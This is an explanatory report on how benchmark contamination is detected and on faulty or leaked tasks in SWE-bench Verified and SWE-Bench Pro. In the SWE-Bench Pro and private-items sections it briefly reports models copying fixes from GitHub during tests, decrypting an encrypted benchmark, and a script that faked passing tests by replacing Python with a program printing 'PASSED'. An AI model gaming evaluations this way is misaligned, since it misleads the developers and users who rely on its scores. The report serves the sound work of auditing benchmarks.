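A model tends to give higher probabilities to the tokens of a text it was trained on. The simplest detector averages the log-probabilities of all the tokens, but easy text gets a high average even if the model was not trained on it. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) proposed using only the tokens with the lowest probabilities. This method, Min-K% Prob, assumes that an unseen text usually contains a few words with very low probabilities under the model, and that a seen text contains fewer.

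The tester runs the text through the model, records the probability of each token given the ones before it, and keeps the lowest k% of them. If E is the number of tokens kept, the score is

Min-K% Prob = (1/E) × the sum of ln p over those E tokens

Shi and colleagues found that k = 20 worked best, so for a ten-token text the method averages the log-probabilities of the two least likely tokens. If those tokens have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, the score is −1.96. Probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001 give a score of −5.76, which means the model is less likely to have seen the text.

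Shi and colleagues first tested the method on Wikipedia articles about events, half of them old enough for the models to have trained on and half about events too recent for that. The method's AUROC averaged 72%, compared with 67% for the simple average over all tokens. They then planted 200 questions from each of four benchmarks in the training text of a 7-billion-parameter model. The AUROC was 86%, compared with 84% for the simple average. The method's AUROC was lower when questions appeared less often or the learning rate was lower. On one benchmark, it fell from 91% to 64% when the learning rate was a tenth as large.

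The Wikipedia result is less convincing than it looks, because old and new articles differ in more than whether the model has seen them. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) reprint some of the new articles in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, and these mention dates in early 2023. A program could pick out such articles without using the model. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested detectors of this type in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, using models with known training data and up to 12 billion parameters. Most results were barely better than guessing. They attribute this partly to the models having seen each text only a few times among a huge number of others, and partly to the blurry line between seen and unseen text. For example, an unseen text may share many phrases with seen ones.

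*Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that Min-K% Prob also gives false alarms on unseen text made up of common words, because such text has few unlikely tokens. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, the method becomes less reliable when the training data contained a paraphrase of the item instead of the item itself. Paraphrasing hardly mattered in Shi and colleagues' Wikipedia test, possibly because the detector was partly picking up the age of the articles.

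More elaborate detectors don't solve the problem. Carlini and colleagues' LiRA estimates whether a model was trained on a text by comparing its loss on that text with the losses of other models, some trained on the text and some not. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes and Shumailov, 2025) applied LiRA to models with up to a billion parameters. LiRA beat guessing, but its AUROC stayed below 70% in practical settings.

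### Pooling many items

A tester can check whether a model has seen a benchmark without deciding whether it has seen each question. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, argue that likelihood methods work on language models if the tester pools many documents. If the scores of single items are independent and normally distributed, and their AUROC is only 55%, then averaging 500 of them gives an AUROC above 99% for telling a seen benchmark from an unseen one.

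But pooling equally amplifies any other consistent difference between the two sets of items. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested a pooled method called LLM Dataset Inference, which compares suspect items with items the model wasn't trained on. They applied it to three sizes of OLMo 2, an open model that was trained on GSM8K's training problems but not on those of MMLU or the reading benchmark DROP. For all three sizes, the method correctly flagged GSM8K but also wrongly flagged MMLU and DROP, perhaps because the training and test questions of those two benchmarks differ in difficulty or style.

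The study ran 335 such checks with three methods, and 201 (60%) gave the correct answer. This count treats inconclusive results as wrong, and the researchers used default settings that they could perhaps have improved for each task.

### The order of the questions

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, test for contamination without a comparable set of unseen items. They compare the probability a model gives to a benchmark's questions in their published order with the probability it gives to the same questions in other orders. When the published order is arbitrary, as it is in many benchmarks, a higher probability for that order suggests that the model has memorised parts of the file.

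The tester joins all the items into one long text in the published order and asks for its log-probability, then shuffles the items and repeats this m times. If b of the shuffled versions are more probable than the published one, then

p = (b + 1)/(m + 1)

This p-value is the chance that the published order would rank at least this high if the model were clean. If a tester makes 99 shuffles and the published order ranks above all of them, b is 0 and p is 0.01. If four shuffles ranked above it, p would be 0.05.

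Getting a very small p-value would require very many shuffles, so Oren and colleagues also use a faster version of the test. They cut the file into about 50 blocks of neighbouring items and shuffle only within each block. For each block, they subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled versions from that of the published version. They then use a t-test to check whether the average difference is above zero.

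To find out how much exposure the contamination test can detect, researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text that included ten small test sets.

| Test set | Copies in training | p-value, block version |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 1 | 0.156 |
| HellaSwag | 1 | 0.478 |
| OpenbookQA | 1 | 0.462 |
| MNLI | 10 | 0.00000000002 |
| TruthfulQA | 10 | 0.0000000000003 |

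The other five sets, with 10 to 100 copies, gave even smaller values. In another experiment, the test detected some sets with two copies and became reliable at around four copies.

The test only detects whether a model read a benchmark file in its published order, so it would miss reworded questions. Developers normally shuffle the questions before fine-tuning, which unintentionally removes the signal. The tester also needs token probabilities.

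False alarms are possible if the published order of the questions isn't arbitrary. If a file numbers its questions or puts similar ones side by side, even an uncontaminated model could give that order a higher probability than a shuffled one. Oren and colleagues suspected this of at least 14 of MMLU's 57 subject files. *MEGAVERSE* (2023), a comparison of models in many languages, reports positive results at the 0.001 level for several 7-billion-parameter models. One flagged benchmark, XQuAD, has several questions about each passage. If its file lists them together, the grouping could have produced the result without any exposure.

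Running many tests also produces some low p-values by chance. Oren and colleagues checked four public models and found little evidence of contamination, apart from a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral 7B on a set of science questions. They ran 28 such tests, not counting MMLU, and if there were no contamination, at least one p-value that low would still appear about 3% of the time.

### Examples from the same benchmark

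Showing a model a few examples from a benchmark usually helps it predict the next one, because it can pick up the format, vocabulary and style. A model that trained on the benchmark has already learned these, so the examples help less and may even disrupt its recall. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference in a method called CoDeC.

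The CoDeC score is the share of a benchmark's items that a model predicts less well when other items from the same benchmark come first. The tester records the average log-probability of each item's tokens, first with the item alone and then with one or more other items in front of it. An item counts as 1 if the average falls, for example from −0.8 to −0.9, and as 0 if the context helps and the average rises, for example from −2.0 to −1.7.

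On 13 models with known training data, CoDeC separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUROC of 99.9%, compared with 78.5% for Min-K% Prob. Zawalski and colleagues treat a CoDeC score above 80% as a warning sign. Most unseen datasets scored below 20%, but some reached 60%, either because they resembled the training data or because their items were so varied that the examples acted as noise. The researchers therefore advise comparing several models on the same dataset.

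CoDeC measures a model's familiarity with a type of text, which the model can have without having seen the test. After Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned a model on some MMLU questions, its CoDeC score was also high on MMLU questions it hadn't seen. They count this as an advantage because the method also catches training on closely related material, but it is a serious weakness for someone who wants to know whether test items leaked. A model legitimately trained on GSM8K's training problems may look contaminated on its test problems. When Zarzecki and colleagues ran CoDeC on OLMo 2, which had seen GSM8K's training problems but not its test problems, the method flagged the test problems for the two smaller versions and failed to flag the training problems for the two larger ones.

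Zawalski and colleagues found very low CoDeC scores for the largest of the more than 40 recent models they checked, which they took as evidence that large models generalise more and memorise less. Given the OLMo 2 result, the scores may also be low because the method loses sensitivity as models grow.

Lau and colleagues built a version of CoDeC that needs only the model's replies. They give the model the beginning of a test item and ask for the next token, once with three other items in front and once without, and record whether the extra items make a wrong prediction right or a right one wrong. They do this at 16 positions per item, chosen where the item shares words with the added examples. On 11 open models, the new version separated seen datasets from unseen ones with an AUROC of 95.2%, close to CoDeC's 96.1%. But when both methods wrongly flagged 5% of unseen datasets, the new version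 caught 89% of the seen ones and CoDeC caught 70%, so methods with similar AUROCs can perform very differently at a fixed false-alarm rate.

The method did not transfer to leading commercial models. It works only if the model continues a given text, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly replied as assistants instead, producing the expected token at about 1% of positions. For Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, datasets they had very probably seen scored about the same as material from 2026. MMLU scored no higher than the 2026 material on any of the five models. This is weak evidence that the models hadn't seen MMLU, because a strong model already predicts most of a familiar benchmark correctly, so the extra examples can change few predictions.

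### Scores on a reference benchmark

*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) defines a model as contaminated if its score on a benchmark is higher than its scores on similar tests would predict, regardless of what was in its training data. This definition also covers a model whose developer inflated the score by repeatedly choosing the best version, even if no benchmark data leaked into training.

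The tester needs a reference benchmark and a set of reference models, since the two benchmarks may differ in difficulty. ConStat fits a curve, H, that converts a score on the reference benchmark into the score that an ordinary model would get on the original. The estimated inflation is

δ = actual score on the original − H(score on the reference)

In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark. Other models with that score get about 37% on the original, but this one gets 72%, so δ is 35 points. To get a p-value, ConStat repeats the calculation many times with random resamples of the questions and reference models.

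The reference benchmark determines what a gap in scores means. If the reference is a reworded copy of the original, a gap suggests that the model memorised the wording. If it consists of new questions of the same type, a gap suggests that the model learned the particular questions. If it is another benchmark of the same ability, a gap suggests that the model learned the style of the original, although a difference between the tests unrelated to contamination could also cause the gap.

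Dekoninck and colleagues fine-tuned 70 models in various ways on test questions or reworded versions of them, and excluded nine whose training went wrong. ConStat detected 89% of the models that had memorised wording and 98% of those that had learned particular questions. The best rival method detected 85% and 71%, even though its thresholds were tuned using questions known to be clean, and a real tester wouldn't have such questions.

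ConStat needs only ordinary answers, so it works on closed models, and it estimates how much the score is inflated. It assumes that exposure to the original benchmark raises scores on that benchmark but not on the reference benchmark. If the gains spread to other questions of the same type, as they did with the MuSR murder mysteries in *Soft Contamination*, the gap between the two scores shrinks or vanishes. ConStat also has trouble with the strongest models. A model that outscores every reference model lies beyond the end of the curve, and one that gets nearly everything right on both benchmarks leaves no gap to measure.

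### What happens with reasoning models

Most of these methods date from when models learned mainly by predicting text. Recent models also learn to reason at length through fine-tuning on worked solutions and reinforcement learning. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested ten detectors on such models. They trained models on half of the questions in each of five mathematics benchmarks and GPQA, using solutions by a stronger model, and checked whether the detectors could tell those questions from the other half.

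A contaminated version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 47.2% on average, 8.8 points more than a version fine-tuned only on other material. Some detection methods identified the contamination. The best, LiRA, had an AUROC of 89%, but it requires data similar to the model's training data, which outsiders usually don't have.

The researchers then briefly trained the contaminated model with reinforcement learning on clean problems. In a separate experiment, they trained four finished reasoning models on the test questions as a final step. The right-hand column below is an average calculated from the paper's results for those four models.

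| Detector | After contaminated fine-tuning | After further reinforcement learning on clean problems | Contamination as the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | 89.1% | 80.1% | 60.4% |
| Average log-probability | 75.5% | 61.3% | 58.3% |
| Min-K% Prob | 75.0% | 61.3% | 58.1% |

Reinforcement learning hid much of the evidence of contamination but left most of the score inflation. Wang and colleagues report 7.1 points of remaining inflation, but they compare against a model that had no reinforcement learning. Compared with a clean model given the same reinforcement learning, the inflation was 5.0 points. They trace the loss of evidence to a standard part of the training algorithm, so it would also happen if a developer had leaked test items into the training data by accident.

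When contamination was the last step in training, the four models' scores rose by between 2.7 and 11.8 points, and most detectors performed close to chance. Training on half of the questions had raised the models' confidence about equally on both halves, so the two halves looked alike. Some of the gain may therefore have come from skill at this type of question rather than recall.

The figures for single benchmarks are unreliable. The mathematics competition AIME has 30 questions a year, split here into 15 seen and 15 unseen. With so few questions, the AUROC of a detector that guesses at random would typically be about 11 points above or below 50%. The averages over six benchmarks are steadier, and the drop after reinforcement learning appeared in nearly every method that had worked before that training.

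### "No detector fired, so the score is clean"

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. If the test items had been in the training data, the detector would have fired.
2. The detector didn't fire.
3. So the items weren't in the training data.
4. If the items weren't in the training data, the score isn't inflated.
5. So the score isn't inflated.

Passing a detector is some evidence that a model is clean, but detectors often miss test items that were in the training data. The ordering test misses a test set that appears only once, and most detectors miss questions that a reasoning model learned at the end of its training. Suppose that 100 of 200 models are contaminated, and that a detector flags 60 of those and 5 of the clean ones. Of the 135 models that pass, 40 are contaminated, or 30%. If the detector catches only 10 contaminated models and still flags 5 clean ones, 49% of those that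 pass are contaminated, barely less than the 50% before testing.

The detector may also have been unable to work, as with Lau and colleagues' method on the Claude models. *EvalSafetyGap* therefore recommends reporting "no contamination detected" alongside the method and level of access.

A score may be inflated even if the test items weren't in the training data, for example by semantic duplicates or by answers found during the test. ConStat partly avoids this problem by measuring the score directly, but it misses inflation that extends to the reference benchmark.

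A negative result is stronger evidence if the same detector has caught similar exposure in a similar model. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that Google's Gemma 3 models probably didn't train on GSM8K's training problems, because Dataset Inference flagged those problems for the other model families they checked but not for Gemma 3. This conclusion is more credible because the method had caught all three OLMo 2 models known to have trained on the problems. However, the method missed the training questions of the medical exam benchmark MedQA in all seven medical models tested, so it may have missed exposure in Gemma 3 too.

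It may not matter much if the ordering test misses one or two verbatim copies, since up to 10 copies hardly helped the small models in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment. But the test also can't detect reworded items used in fine-tuning, which can raise scores far more.

### When a positive result is strong evidence

A test that misses many contaminated models can still be trusted when it flags one, provided it rarely flags clean ones. Suppose one model in a hundred is contaminated, and a test catches 60% of those but flags only one clean model in a thousand. About 86% of the models it flags will be contaminated.

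It is difficult to show that a contamination test rarely gives false alarms. Zhang and colleagues argue that ordinary likelihood tests can't show this for a large commercial model. To measure how often the test would flag a clean model, the tester would have to retrain the same model without the suspect items, which is prohibitively expensive and requires the secret training data. Testers instead compare the suspect texts with newer ones the model hasn't trained on, but the newer texts also differ in other ways. Unpublished material by the same author isn't a safe comparison either, because even a model that never trained on the published texts may have trained on other people's quotations and discussions of them.

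Zhang and colleagues propose that a benchmark's makers add something random to their file before publishing it, such as a nine-digit number. They can later rank the possible numbers by the probability a model assigns to each. If the model hasn't seen the file, the real number is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. The chance that it lands in the top k of N possibilities is at most k/N, so it would land in the top 1,000 of a billion by luck at most one time in a million. This holds however the developer trained the model.

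The ordering test has the same kind of guarantee if the benchmark's makers shuffled the questions at random before publication. Oren and colleagues urge makers to do this and to say that they did. If the file was properly shuffled, a p-value like the one for MNLI leaves no reasonable doubt that the model had been exposed to the file.

Zhang and colleagues also accept extraction as proof, meaning that a model reproduces a long passage it is very unlikely to have produced by chance. OpenAI looked for this kind of evidence when it probed models for memorised fixes to SWE-bench tasks. A short answer such as "72" is not proof, because a model can work it out.

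Proving that a model has seen a benchmark doesn't prove that its score is inflated. A large gap in ConStat, by contrast, is evidence that the score is too high for the model's general ability, but it doesn't show whether the cause was a leak, heavy practice on similar questions or an unsuitable reference benchmark.

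## Faulty tests and memorised fixes in SWE-bench

The same benchmark item can have a faulty test that lowers a model's score and a leaked answer that raises it. The best-documented case is SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark in which models repair real bugs in open-source software. OpenAI helped clean it up in 2024, then abandoned it in February 2026 and recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026.

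### How a bug report becomes a test item

SWE-bench's tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A user describes a problem in a post called an issue, and a developer later submits a change that fixes it, usually with new tests. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to fix the problem itself. A program then runs two groups of tests that the model never sees. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and pass after the original fix. Tests in the second group pass before and after the original fix, and check that the model hasn't broken anything else. The model's change has to pass every test in both groups.

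SWE-bench reuses the tests that developers wrote when they fixed each issue. These executable tests are easy to collect, but the developers wrote them to check one particular fix. In one task, a scikit-learn user reports that the "copy" setting has no effect. The hidden test requires a warning that the setting is out of date, in the exact words the developers agreed on while discussing the fix. A model that sees only the user's report has practically no chance of producing that wording.

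To remove such tasks, OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators had 93 Python developers review 1,699 tasks from the benchmark. Three developers rated each task, which was removed if any of them found a serious problem. They flagged unfair tests in 61.1% of tasks and vague descriptions in 38.3%, and the filter removed 68.3% overall. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the roughly 540 tasks that remained. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of them, about twice its score on the original benchmark. OpenAI warned even then that models had probably trained on the public code behind the tasks.

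### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

The filtering that produced SWE-bench Verified missed many faulty tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review, limited to the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found material faults in 82 (59.4%). In 49 tasks (35.5%) the tests were too strict, in 26 (18.8%) they checked features that the description didn't mention, and the other 7 had miscellaneous faults. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI reviewed only tasks that o3 often failed. At least 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are faulty, and the true share could be higher because the review left out the other 362.

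One of the strict tests is for pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of it. The issue is a request for the diagrams to show the type of each variable. The original fix added a function called get_annotation to do some of this work, and the hidden tests import that function by name. A model could fully solve the problem with a differently named function, or without a new function, but the test file would stop with an import error before checking any diagrams.

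In a task from the mathematics library sympy, the original change fixed three separate problems in one function. The description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so models often fix the described problem and still fail the tests.

If no honest solver could pass any of the 82 faulty tasks, a model that solved everything else would score 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, about 14 tasks short of that.

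The assumption is probably too strong, because OpenAI describes the faulty tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible" and acknowledges that some models might create a function like get_annotation on their own. But even as a rough ceiling, 83.6% makes the top scores hard to interpret, because a score of 80.9% could come from an excellent coding model that fails every faulty task or from a weaker one that passes dozens of them from memory.

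### What the models remembered

OpenAI also looked for signs that models had seen the tasks in training. It gave GPT-5 each task's description, tests and original fix, and had it question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had 15 turns per task to get them to reveal details, and could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much each reply revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away.

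All three models revealed details of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's ID to reproduce a change to the username rule in Django, a framework for building websites, including the line numbers. GPT-5.2, given a fragment of another Django task's description, wrote the exact condition that the original fix had added. The published example for Claude is weaker evidence of memorisation, because Claude quoted a comment and some code that the fix deleted, which it could have seen in any older copy of the library. The question also already included the fix's purpose.

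OpenAI published only a few of these examples, and did not report how many of the 500 tasks each model remembered.

GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. These tasks account for 6.2 points of the score, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%). In one of them, the tests require a new Django parameter called edit_only, which isn't explicitly requested in the description. GPT-5.2's reasoning includes the suggestion that the parameter may have been added around version 4.1, which is in Django's release notes. This is derivative contamination, since the model didn't need to have seen the benchmark itself.

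*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an experiment by Liang and colleagues in which models recalled the right file path up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench and up to 53% for other projects. The gap suggests memorisation, but part of it may reflect how well known the SWE-bench projects are, since a model can learn Django's file layout without memorising a particular fix.

Press (2026), one of SWE-bench's creators, rejects the charge that public data makes such benchmarks invalid. He argues that models don't memorise the answers, because scores start near 0%. This is a fair point about the first models tested, but it provides little evidence about models trained years later, after the fixes had been copied and discussed many times. The Django examples are also hard to explain without memorisation.

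### Why memory helps most on faulty tasks

A strong model gains little from having memorised the fix for a sound task, because it can work out the fix itself. Memorisation helps much more when the tests require something the task description doesn't state, such as a function name that the developer chose arbitrarily. Even a strong model's accuracy on such a task is close to zero unless it has seen the fix in training.

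Suppose two models each solve 95% of the 418 tasks without known faults and none of the 82 faulty ones, so both score 79.4%. If one has also memorised the hidden requirement in half of the faulty tasks, it gains 41 tasks and scores 87.6%. If it has instead memorised the fixes to 41 sound tasks, it gains only about two tasks, or 0.4 points. As models get closer to solving every sound task, their ranking depends more on which of them have memorised the faulty ones.

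Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, used two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to assess from each task's description and tests whether a reasonable correct fix could fail. They counted a task as overspecified only if both models flagged it. On tasks where the answer was already known, the two models together caught 89% of the overspecified ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. On SWE-bench Verified, they flagged 117 tasks, or 23%.

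The 30 best public submissions solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average, compared with 88% of the other tasks. An agent that passes a flagged task must have guessed the missing detail, inferred it from the surrounding code, or remembered it. Even if all those passes came from memory, the submissions failed more than two thirds of the flagged tasks, so they had not memorised the whole benchmark. Memory may still explain a few points of the difference between leading models. OpenAI's claim that gains on Verified "increasingly reflect" exposure to the benchmark is plausible for the last few points, but its published data don't fully support it.

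Aggarwal and Hu also checked how much the strict tests had lowered scores. They had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the unstated requirements in the flagged tasks and regraded 2,186 failed attempts, of which 61% passed. Loosening any test lets more attempts pass, so for comparison they did the same to tasks that neither model had flagged, where 29% passed. If all the newly passing attempts were correct, each of the 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, or 6.6 to 12 percentage points. These gains are upper bounds because some loosened tests were too lenient. One accepts any absolute file path that names pylint, including wrong ones.

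### SWE-Bench Pro and its broken tasks

In February 2026 OpenAI advised developers to report scores on SWE-Bench Pro instead. Its public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects. People added a list of requirements to each issue so that models wouldn't have to guess. OpenAI's questioner had found fewer and milder signs of memorisation in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model had reproduced a complete fix word for word.

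The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, tests and the models' attempts. AI agents investigated each flagged task by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process identified 200 broken tasks (27.4% of all tasks). Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and counted 249 as broken (34.1%). In one example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the task description specifies one space but the hidden test requires two.

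A score of 80.3% means that the model passed 587 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, 531 are sound, so the model passed at least 56 broken tasks. By the engineers' count, 482 tasks are sound, which would mean the model passed at least 105 broken ones.

Many of these passes may not come from memorised fixes. Some broken tasks have lenient tests, which accept incomplete fixes. A model can also guess a missing detail from the style of the nearby code, and the auditors may have called some fair tasks broken. But lenient tests can't account for all of the passes. The agents considered lenient tests the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark, or about 30 tasks, and the engineers in 9.4%, or about 69. Even if the model passed all of those tasks, at least 26 passes by the agents' count, or 36 by the engineers', would remain on tasks with other faults.

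Models may also have passed by remembering the fixes, looking them up during the test or tampering with the grading. There is direct evidence that models looked up fixes. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report that one leading model copied the original fix from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. When they blocked GitHub and reran those tasks, the model solved only 237 of them again. Rerunning only the solved tasks exaggerates the loss, since a few would fail the second time by chance. Another repair project, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, counted both lost and gained passes after blocking such leaks, and found that one model lost 186 and gained 15.

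Dan and colleagues also showed that the old grader was easy to tamper with, because it ran in the same environment the agent had just used. A script that fixed nothing but replaced Python with a program that printed "PASSED" got full marks.

Developers suspect memorisation on Pro, though it is harder to establish there than on Verified. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI attached a note about memorisation to GPT-5.5's score on Pro. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screened both benchmarks for signs of memorised problems and left the flagged problems out of its headline results for Claude Opus 4.7.

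### OpenAI's interest and the outside audits

OpenAI audits benchmarks on which its own models compete. In mid-June 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index because models had been copying solutions. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's coding agent had scored only 31 on Pro, and that the switch raised its index score from 65 to 76, ahead of an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI withdrew its support for Pro a few weeks later. Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026) accuses the company of a double standard in its headline and dates the announcement to 9 July, just after the rival model Grok 4.5 had overtaken OpenAI.

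OpenAI's audits are also hard to check because, as Ganhotra notes, the company did not publish a list of the tasks it considered broken in either benchmark. *One to More, More to One* (2026) describes removing every Pro task with published evidence of a fault. A public audit by Kim accounted for 112 removals and OpenAI's audit for one.

Others had reached similar conclusions before OpenAI. The LessWrong forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* appeared the day after OpenAI first recommended Pro. Its author used Claude to audit 100 random tasks and found many tests that barely checked the requested feature. In one task, a developer had mistakenly made the operator "is not one of" behave like "is one of". The benchmark kept the tests from before the correction, so they reject a correct solution. A commenter who audited the whole set judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable and said the benchmark's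 maintainers never replied.

VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* covers an audit by Datacurve, which had an interest in the result as the company behind DeepSWE. On 30 random SWE-bench Pro tasks, the tests rejected 24% of the solutions that a judge model rated correct and accepted 8.5% of those it rated wrong. If the 24% rate held for the whole benchmark, a model that solved every task correctly would score about 76%, less than the 80.3% a real model achieved. Either the small sample exaggerates the problem, or the leading models match the tests' hidden requirements more often than correct solutions usually do.

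| Audit of SWE-Bench Pro | What it counted | Share of the 731 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, agents and a researcher | Broken for any reason | 27.4% |
| OpenAI, engineers | Broken for any reason | 34.1% |
| Commenter on *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* | Unsolvable | 15% to 24% |
| Kim, as used in *One to More, More to One* | Faults with published evidence | 15.3% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Tests that demand unstated details | 35% |
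| Dan and colleagues | Repaired or removed for any reason | 66% |

The figures differ partly because the audits counted different things. The last figure is high because 228 of the 480 tasks that Dan and colleagues changed needed only repairs to the grading setup or a note about it. They found 141 tasks (19%) whose tests required something the task didn't state. All of the audits found enough faults to matter when leading models are a few points apart, so the evidence for OpenAI's main finding doesn't come only from OpenAI.

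### AI agents as auditors

Most of these audits relied on AI models, which have made it affordable to check whole benchmarks. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) introduces BenchGuard, a system that looks for contradictions between a task's instructions, tests and reference solution. The makers of one scientific benchmark confirmed 12 of the faults it found. An audit of 50 bioinformatics tasks cost less than $15.

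Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, ran agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and the agents reported major faults in 25.7% of the tasks. The agents flagged the pylint and sympy tasks without access to OpenAI's post. Human reviewers checked 25 of the major faults reported in SWE-bench Verified and confirmed 92%. They fully confirmed only 73% of a sample of 56 from a dozen benchmarks, so the 25.7% figure probably somewhat overstates the share of tasks with real major faults. The agents also miss some faults. An earlier version found 14 of 21 that the maintainers of another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2, had fixed independently.

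A model used to audit a test may also share blind spots with the models being tested. In OpenAI's audit, the engineers were more likely than the agents to call a task broken, and they found a larger number of lenient tests.

### The repaired benchmark

In October 2026 Scale AI, which maintains Pro, responded to the criticism with a new version, made with another company, Reflection AI. Dan and colleagues repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, which left 642. If a test required something the instructions didn't mention, they added it to the instructions. They discarded tasks that would have needed a substantially different test. An engineer who hadn't seen the original task or its fix then had to solve each task from the revised instructions alone. Agents can no longer reach the internet while they work, and the grader runs their changes in a fresh environment.

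One repaired task asks for a list of the applications on a Mac. If an application's name can't be read, the hidden test expects "Sample", but models kept reporting "Sample.app", a reasonable reading of the old instructions. Once the instructions said to drop the ".app" ending, every system in the comparison solved the task. Of 27 tasks with repaired instructions, 18 had not been solved by any system tried on the old version, and all the leading systems now solve 15 of those. Missing instructions had been the main obstacle in these 15 tasks, and the models evidently hadn't memorised the answers.

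Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the new version, or all but four tasks. The repaired instructions give every model the details that were missing, which removes much of the advantage of having memorised the fixes for faulty tasks. But Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the original fixes are still public and older than every model tested, and that blocking the internet doesn't erase what a model learned in training. Scores this high can't distinguish a model that has memorised the fixes from one that can write them.

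## Private items and items collected after training

Anyone can read the fixes behind the SWE-bench tasks, and current models trained on the web after those fixes appeared. A benchmark's makers can try to avoid this kind of contamination by keeping items out of the places where developers collect training data, or by using only items created after the model's training cutoff.

A private test item, such as an unpublished exam question from 2019, is protected from contamination for every model as long as it stays secret. A contest problem posted online this morning is protected only for models that have already finished training, so it loses that protection once developers train new ones.

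### Unpublished items, encryption and canary strings

When a benchmark's items are private, outsiders have to trust its makers' work. Outsiders could find errors in MMLU's answer keys because its questions are public, but only the makers of a private benchmark can check it for such errors. Users also have to trust that nobody with access to the items has passed them to a developer.

Some benchmark makers publish an encrypted file instead, often with the key or instructions for decrypting it. A person can read the items, but a program that copies web pages collects only meaningless characters. This prevents accidental contamination as long as nobody who decrypts the file reposts the plain text. It doesn't stop a capable agent from decrypting the file during the test, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with BrowseComp.

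A canary string is a unique run of characters that benchmark makers put in their files so that model developers can find and delete those files from their training data. Benchmark makers must trust every developer to run the search. The search also misses copies of the questions that lack the string, and a forum post quoting a question, or a translation of one, will rarely include it. The string can also provide evidence of exposure, because a model that can complete a long random string has almost certainly trained on some document containing it, though not necessarily on the questions.

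Testing a closed model makes private questions less secret, because the evaluator has to send them to the company's servers. The company could keep the questions and train on them. It wouldn't receive the answers, but its staff or a stronger model could work them out. With an open-weight model, the evaluator can run the whole test on their own computers.

### GSM1k, a private counterpart to GSM8K

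In 2024 the data company Scale AI commissioned GSM1k, a set of new problems meant to match GSM8K, and kept it private. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) used the set in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* to check whether models' high scores on GSM8K would carry over to new problems.

People wrote all of the problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took about the same number of steps and wrote a new one of that length. Reviewers checked each problem, and then other people solved it without seeing the intended answer. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 remained after this step and 1,375 passed a final audit. The researchers then selected 1,205 whose answers were about as large as GSM8K's, since models make more mistakes with large numbers.

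Several checks suggest that GSM1k and GSM8K are similar. Nineteen people tried to pick the one GSM1k problem from a set of five and succeeded 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, 14 other people solved an average of 4.36 GSM1k problems and 4.07 GSM8K problems, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which were trained only on data from before GSM8K's publication, also did about equally well on both, but they are too weak at arithmetic for this result to show much.

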